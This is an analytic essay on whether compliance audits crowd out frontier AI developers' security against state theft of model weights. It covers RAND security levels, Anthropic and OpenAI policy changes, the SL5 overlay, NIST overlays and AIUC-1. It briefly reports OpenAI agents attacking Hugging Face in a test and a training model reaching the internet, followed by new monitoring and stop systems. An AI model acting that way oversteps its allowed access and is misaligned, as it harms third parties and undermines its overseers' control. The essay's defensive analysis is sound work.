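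Promises are also weak evidence of conduct, since a company may do more or less than it promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because AI is a young field and those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, so the companies could promise much more than they do. Stelling and colleagues also warned that documented commitments may not reflect practice.

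Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and said that its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, included practices beyond what the law required. Keeping the documents separate may keep the companies from treating the legal minimum as their own target. It may also make the voluntary policy easier to weaken, because a regulator is more likely to enforce the document written for the law.

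### How secure outsiders think the developers are

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. She said developers' researchers sometimes still kept model weights on laptops. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

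These are estimates by people who want stronger security, and neither source gives a breakdown by company. The essay mentions two measures from Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 that are steps towards SL4. One allows only approved software to run. The other limits how fast data can leave, but Anthropic enforces this limit in the network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

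If the estimates are about right, they are evidence against the claim that developers do no more than the audits require. Most SL2 measures have counterparts in SOC 2 and ISO 27001, so a company that stopped once it had its certificates would probably be near SL2. The developers seem to have gone further, to about the level Ladish expected companies to reach just to protect valuable property. The missing-buyer account predicts they would slow down there, because the next level mostly protects other people.

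Audits could still have delayed developers' security improvements. A developer that reached SL3 in 2026 might have reached it in 2025 with fewer auditors to satisfy. Two rough estimates made a year apart can't show whether audits caused such a delay.

### Anthropic narrows its standard, then rewrites its policy

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. After this change, the standard no longer covered a spy who got a job at the company through an ordinary bribe from a foreign government, though it arguably had before.

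Anthropic describes this as a minor revision in its log and gives no reason for it. Nothing in the log suggests that an auditor asked for the change or that audit work had left too few people to guard against insiders. But the change resembles a problem with audits: a company that writes its own standard can make it easier to meet, and anyone who later checks whether the company meets ASL-3 will use the easier version.

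The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two kinds of model. The first could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI. For the first kind, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers. For the second, its plans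 include ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal work.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to competition. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explanation is close to the missing-buyer account.

A company that wants to release models more freely also has a motive to blame its competitors, so the explanation shouldn't count as proof. The policy contains a partial test of the company's sincerity. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had almost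 no meaningful commitments left about releasing models.

The new policy also sets up two kinds of outside review. In the first, about once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could report full compliance even if a competent spy could copy the weights. In the second, outsiders assess the reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports, including whether they disagree with the main claims. This second review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it. If managers came to rely on the yearly review because it happens more predictably, the policy could produce the ceiling effect that critics expect from SOC 2.

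### A security project that Anthropic postponed

The best public example of diversion at a frontier developer comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with deadlines. In February 2026 the company promised that by 1 April it would begin one to three "moonshot" security projects to prepare for the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the seven original candidates. By 2 April the company had begun two.

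One was a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other, which wasn't on the original list, was a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. That would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model.

The first phase of the prototype, an inventory of the necessary parts with rough costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the resources for a broader programme of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety (Anthropic, 2026). Early discussions had also made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years.

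The delay partly fits the diversion account. A project meant to stop the most capable attackers slipped by four and a half months because other security work needed the same resources, but Anthropic didn't mention an audit. It described the broader programme as major hardening against attempts to compromise its weights and training, so much of that work may also protect against a catastrophe. The public roadmap is partly redacted, and an outsider can't tell whether any item on the longer list came from an auditor.

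Recent mistakes are a more likely cause. In March and April, Anthropic had accidentally exposed source code and information about an unreleased model, and unauthorised users had reached that model through a contractor's access. Anthropic didn't say that these lapses led to the decision, but they make its argument about weak links more convincing, because an isolated network would do little good if outsiders could still get in through a contractor.

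Anthropic reported in October that it had resumed the postponed work. It had built the prototype, listed the controls it would need, and begun using some of them. It now planned to run some models for users in isolated environments in the near future, a more hopeful position than in May. It had spent most of its effort measuring how much the restrictions would slow down its staff. It had not concentrated on the matching physical security, "in favor of other work" that it didn't name.

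### OpenAI and the Astra model

In August 2026, OpenAI held back some of its most valuable work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework.

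Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI said it had begun to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and to interrupt risky activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

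OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deserves some of the credit. Since April 2025, it had required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, even one the company never meant to release. An ordinary SOC 2 report on OpenAI's products would not have created that requirement.

But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the framework still didn't specify those safeguards for Critical capability. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, yet in August 2026 it was rewriting its rules with Astra already near the threshold. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and the July attack probably made stopping urgent. Since both happened within a few weeks, nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Competition would have pushed OpenAI to keep going.

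The case is useful evidence on whether audits become a ceiling on security. OpenAI had updated its list of audited products on 28 July, three weeks before it announced the paused training run, and it clearly didn't think those audits made its research systems safe enough. However, a company can do only what audits require for years and then do more after an accident. Target also paid for better security after its breach, which doesn't show what it would have spent in a year without one.

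OpenAI stopped work again in the autumn, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a system that can stop a research model's outputs within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now contains and monitors its models from training onwards, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow down releases.

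Developers haven't stopped releases altogether. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rates as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Most of these measures protect against misbehaving models. They specifically address catastrophic risk, and tighter limits on network access should also hinder theft. But a company could monitor its models very well and still have an engineer who copies the weights for a foreign government, so OpenAI's spending in 2026 is weaker evidence about protection against theft.

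### Other reasons for the shortfall

The main drawback of better security is probably slower research. Thiergart said that separating information as strictly as secret American programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively, and that few top engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A manager who refuses to isolate a network for these reasons would refuse even if the company had never been audited.

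The companies' investors have provided plenty of money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites valuations in early 2026 of $852 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic, and says the companies have spent the capital they raised mainly on computing power. At companies of this size, computing power takes up far more money that could go to security than audit fees do. Skilled staff are harder to find, so it is more plausible that audits divert staff from security than money. But a developer could also move engineers from its products to security. Moving a hundred would add far more people than dropping an audit that occupied ten of the security team for a few months.

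Some measures also take a long time to build. In its prototype, Anthropic looked at the systems that would take longest to change before it could run an isolated network. In October it added goals for physical security at data centres, saying these mattered more as it built its own. A developer that rents space in someone else's building can't easily redesign it. Long lead times explain why a company that started in 2026 remains exposed in 2027, but not why it didn't start earlier. Thiergart thought in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late.

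Dependence on government is a good explanation for the absence of SL5 but a weaker one for the absence of SL4. Thiergart said only SL5 needs industry and government to build a solution together. Official security clearances, for instance, take too long for AI companies, and many of their technical staff aren't American citizens. Yet Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat SL4 as a task for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that it can't be sure competitors will bear the same cost.

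Developers may also doubt the threat or think it is distant. Anthropic wrote that it "may, at some point in the future" be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. It wasn't dismissing foreign states, since it had already seen sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage. But managers tend to deal with last month's mistake before a danger they expect in the future, as the order of Anthropic's projects in May suggests.

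These explanations can all be true at once, and none of them depends on audits. Audits could still have a small effect, for example if a compliance deadline occupies an engineer who was also needed for work on the isolated network.

### The records that would show crowding out

Measuring that difference would take internal records of security budgets, staff assignments and rejected proposals.

Anthropic's archive of goals is a partial substitute. It gives the dates of a postponed project, the company's reason for postponing it, and the work that took priority. It also contains something close to a list of unchosen proposals. The seven candidates from February included continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system that would keep everyone, including researchers, from handling the raw weights. Neither became one of the two moonshot projects. The archive doesn't explain why, and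 Anthropic may have pursued them elsewhere.

The archive also leaves out the number of people involved and the dates of Anthropic's audits, which would help show whether the audits caused the delay. The delay would be real evidence of crowding out if auditors had been collecting evidence in the first weeks of May 2026 and the engineers who left the prototype had spent those weeks answering them, but not if the engineers had spent the time closing the gaps behind the spring's mistakes. Anthropic's staff and board receive the unredacted roadmap, so they are much better placed than outsiders to find out.

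## Attempts to write catastrophe-specific measures into audit standards

Several groups have recently tried to change what auditors look for, and their attempts offer a public test of the claim about credibility. If the trust that people earn through compliance work carries over, they should be able to add measures that no customer has asked for. Otherwise, new standards will mostly cover what customers already want.

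### How an overlay works

Many American organisations choose their security controls from NIST SP 800-53, a government catalogue. A typical entry states a requirement and leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. One entry, for example, requires a diverse set of technologies for whichever parts of a system the organisation specifies. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a special kind of system. Its writers pick the relevant entries, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. An assessor who already knows the catalogue then has to learn only the additions.

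The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wrote an overlay to protect frontier developers from the most capable states. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, assumes an attack by roughly 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. For the entry on diverse technologies, the Task Force specified the devices that encrypt traffic between a developer's sites. Each link needs at least two of these devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

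The June update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. The Task Force started with measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and security features that chipmakers have to design into processors. Some of the building rules have no equivalent in the catalogue, so they have their own chapter, which draws on US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence.

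### One control, from base text to overlay

Entry SC-7(10) in the catalogue requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration (taking data out without permission) and to test its defences as often as it thinks necessary. NIST suggests methods such as watching for unusual traffic and installing software that blocks leaks. An ordinary office could meet the requirement with these methods.

The Task Force kept NIST's wording and added a specific defence. Under it, a developer keeps its most dangerous models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, as in RAND's SL4. The limit still works if an attacker gets past every other defence unnoticed.

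Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants a thief to need at least a year to copy them. Outgoing data would have to be limited to about 63 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens a second, or some 300 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A research team could probably work within that limit, especially if it removed the model's long internal reasoning before the answers left the enclave, as the Task Force suggests, but a chatbot with millions of users could not. The Task Force had in mind a developer that uses its best models mainly to automate its own research. For a developer that depends on sales to customers, the measure conflicts with the business that funds its audits.

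The limit would also be easy to audit, since an assessor could send a large dummy file through the boundary and time it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that rewarding audited work does less damage when the other work can be measured too, so the limit is better than asking whether a company has "appropriate" protection.

But the Task Force lets the developer decide how low to set the limit, how often to test it and which models are dangerous enough to need an enclave. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the buildings. A cautious company could use this freedom well, but a less cautious one could set the threshold just high enough to exempt its best model, much as a company can leave its training cluster out of a SOC 2 report.

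The Task Force thanked OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, for contributing, while noting that this didn't mean they endorsed the contents. People in such jobs usually have some responsibility for their companies' audits, yet these contributors were helping to plan defences against states. This is evidence that compliance work doesn't confine security chiefs to compliance. However, advising on a draft takes a few days of somebody's time, while building an enclave could be very expensive and slow down research.

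The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, but no developer is required to. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a description of a research placement, the Task Force is working on the next version of the standard and on voluntary industry standards with NIST and the developers. Anthropic may have come closest to adopting the standard with its prototype of an isolated research environment, which resembles parts of it but is still far from protecting the company's main models.

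### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST is also writing overlays for AI. In October 2026 it replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. It plans separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites companies to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

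The most detailed draft is an outline on predictive AI that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. Its two examples are a system that forecasts when machines will need repairs and one that screens job applicants. It also adapts SC-7(10), which allows a direct comparison.

| | Original catalogue | SL5 overlay | NIST's draft for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to stay inside | Information in general | The weights of the most dangerous models | A model's algorithms, data structures and training data |
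| Expected attack | Any | Copying the weights in bulk | Drawing out information through use of the system |
| Main defence | The organisation chooses | A hardware limit on outgoing data | Tests for inputs that make a model reveal more than it should |
| When it applies | Not specified | Whenever a system has direct access to the weights, including in training | Deployment and maintenance |
| How often to test | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | Depends on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is |

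NIST's draft doesn't address theft by states. It assumes that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact, the middle of three federal levels, below the one for failures that could be severe or catastrophic. It also suggests that exfiltration may matter less during development and training, because ordinary IT methods may prevent it there. That is reasonable for a factory's maintenance software, but unreleased models may be a foreign spy's main target at a frontier developer. NIST asked for comments on the "moderate" assumption, so a later draft may change it.

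The overlay for AI developers is more likely to cover theft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the project may address, and *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a plan to link the catalogue to existing NIST guidance on securing models and managing their misuse. But NIST is behind schedule. It first hoped to publish a draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then by the end of June 2026. In late October its project page still had only the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

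### AIUC-1 and the AICPA

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), has spread much faster. Its maker, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that its founders are Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, and that its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire, a role closer to sales than to securing model weights.

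AIUC was trying to solve a problem for businesses, which it said hesitate to use AI because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong (Insurance Journal, 2025). A company that wants a certificate chooses an agent and an approved auditor. The auditor reviews code, settings and logs, and AIUC tries thousands of hostile prompts on the agent, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the few approved audit firms. Schellman (2026), the first such firm, said AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. Attacking a live system every quarter is clearly better than checking whether someone signed an access review.

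LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Two of them concern harm to society, one covering cyberattacks and the other catastrophic misuse. According to Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, catastrophic misuse includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether every applicant must meet both controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says a company should "implement or document" guardrails, so describing protections that somebody else built into the model may be enough.

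Neither control would stop a state from stealing model weights. Many companies that want an agent certified rent the underlying model and never hold its weights, so a rule on protecting weights would make little sense for them.

Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May. KPMG (2026) announced one in August for a platform called aIQ Capture, after more than 900 tests. According to Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Sensiba's first audit was for Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, and BlackLine, whose platform handles companies' financial operations, followed in November. None of these four certified companies is a frontier developer. Fieldguide and KPMG also make money from auditing, so their early interest is weak evidence of what ordinary customers demand.

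In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the partners called it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for accountants, says the offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. If it sells well, a control on catastrophic misuse will reach many more companies than a specialist standard could. But business risk is mostly risk to the buyer and seller, and it is too early to know how many companies will buy the combined audit.

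In autumn 2026, the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria. They would help against theft by states only if they limited management's freedom to choose the objectives, or at least required a frontier developer to state whether stopping foreign spies was one of them. More thorough checks on existing objectives would still let a developer leave that one out.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* criticizes AIUC's business model because the company writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026)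 also argues for insurance, on the grounds that a premium disciplines companies faster than a government framework does.

That argument is good for moderate losses but much weaker for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million has a strong interest in preventing a $40 million mistake. But it would pay the same $50 million for a disaster that costs the public $10 billion as for one that costs $100 million. Unless a law makes the insured company liable for the whole loss and requires it to carry that much insurance, the premium won't reflect most of the danger.

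These attempts give the credibility claim mixed support. People with standing in the compliance world got a control on catastrophic misuse into a product that ordinary businesses buy, with the AICPA's backing. But that control costs most of the companies concerned little, and the expensive measures are in the SL5 draft, which no customer demands. AIUC-1 had paying users and a partnership with the AICPA about 15 months after AIUC's public launch, while NIST was still working towards its first public draft. Government agencies are often slow for other reasons, but the pattern fits the missing-buyer account, in which standards spread quickly when somebody wants to pay for the result.

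### Remedies for a ceiling effect

Hiring skilled attackers is a more direct way to stop managers from treating a certificate as enough. A developer could put a dummy file the size of its weights on its real systems and pay a team to steal it. An outcome-based standard could require this exercise, which tests whether the defenses work instead of checking the paperwork. According to MATS, the Task Force's work also includes designing such tests for SL5.

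A failed defence in such a test is more informative than a successful one. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while the attackers in the SL5 threat model, 1,000 people working for two years, would put in 2,000, or 800 times as much. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the chance of success for a team of that quality could be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The developer can make the test more realistic by giving the team a head start, such as an employee's password or a copy of the source code. The developer also has to keep the test plans secret, as the leaked test at Y-12 showed.

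Governments could also raise the required level as models become more capable, which would keep raising the ceiling without removing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their training and weights, and that the rules later become stricter and more precise. It uses RAND's levels as an example and suggests halting frontier training runs that don't meet the standards.

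The main difficulty is timing, because the strongest protections take years to build. The requirement would therefore have to depend on a forecast of a model's abilities, and the people best able to make that forecast work for the company that would have to pay for the protections. A forecast that is too low would leave the model exposed, as under the EU's Code. If the forecast is too high, the developer spends years preparing for a danger that hasn't arrived, while its competitors may not be doing the same.

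Changing the audit report would cost much less. An auditor could write, "The controls we tested were not designed to stop a foreign intelligence service or an employee working for one." A board that read this would find it harder to treat the report as proof of security against states. Foreign spies would learn little from the sentence, since they can presumably guess as much. But after a few years it might become standard wording that nobody reads, and it wouldn't persuade customers to pay for security that mainly protects other people.

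To keep audits from diverting resources, a board could set aside money and engineers for catastrophe-specific work and forbid managers to borrow them for an audit. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't. But a strict rule would also prevent some sensible changes of plan. It would have stopped Anthropic from postponing its isolated prototype in favour of broader hardening, which may have been the right decision. A board could also follow the rule and still shrink the protected budget each year. And protecting the budget doesn't increase the number of suitable engineers a company can hire.

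Finally, someone other than the audited company could pay the auditor. Developers might contribute to a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors paid from it. An auditor who doesn't depend on repeat business has less reason to be lenient. AIQA Global (2026), a firm that rates how companies govern AI, published principles that require assurers to have no commercial entanglement with the organisations they evaluate. In its announcement, AIQA mentions a law firm as its first commercial client, which suggests that the principle is hard to apply when the organisations that want a rating are the obvious ones to charge for it.

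Independent payment also wouldn't change what the audit covers. An honest, well-paid auditor given a list of ordinary controls would report accurately on those controls. Independent payment is most useful when combined with a test of the right thing, such as an attempt to steal the dummy file.

### Working through compliance or apart from it

People who want better protection against catastrophes could spend their time joining the bodies that write audit standards, building a reputation there and trying to add stronger measures. Or they could leave audits to others and work on isolated networks and insider threats.

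The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues for the first approach in the case of AI agents, with new rules extending the frameworks that companies already use, because replacing them creates a sprawl of overlapping standards. The SL5 Task Force uses an overlay for a similar reason. A security chief can give her existing staff a list of additions instead of teaching them a new system. A common standard also spreads the cost among competitors, and once a measure is in a contract or a law, it no longer depends on one executive's support.

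The case for keeping work on catastrophic risks separate from audit standards rests more on reasoning about incentives than on named campaigners. Members of a standards body need measures that most companies can accept, so they may remove whatever is too costly or too specific to frontier developers. Even if a strong measure survives, each company may define the scope of its audit so that the measure hardly applies. A specialist could spend three years on a standard and end up with one optional line about model weights. RAND's concern that a prescriptive framework can draw attention to someone else's checklist applies to specialists as well as companies.

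A general audit standard is useful when thousands of sellers have to reassure thousands of buyers they will never meet. But only a few companies hold the weights that a state would most want to steal, and specialists can talk to their security chiefs directly, as the Task Force has done. An extra control in AIUC-1 would mostly reach companies like BlackLine, which are not expected to guard a frontier model.

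Frontier developers depend on many suppliers, including chipmakers, builders, cloud companies and hundreds of smaller contractors, any of which might give a spy a way in. A common written standard is worth the effort for these suppliers because a developer can put it into contracts and require each supplier to pass it on to its subcontractors, as the SL5 overlay recommends. Even a network equipment maker that doesn't care about catastrophic AI risk would then have a reason to comply, because it could otherwise lose the order.
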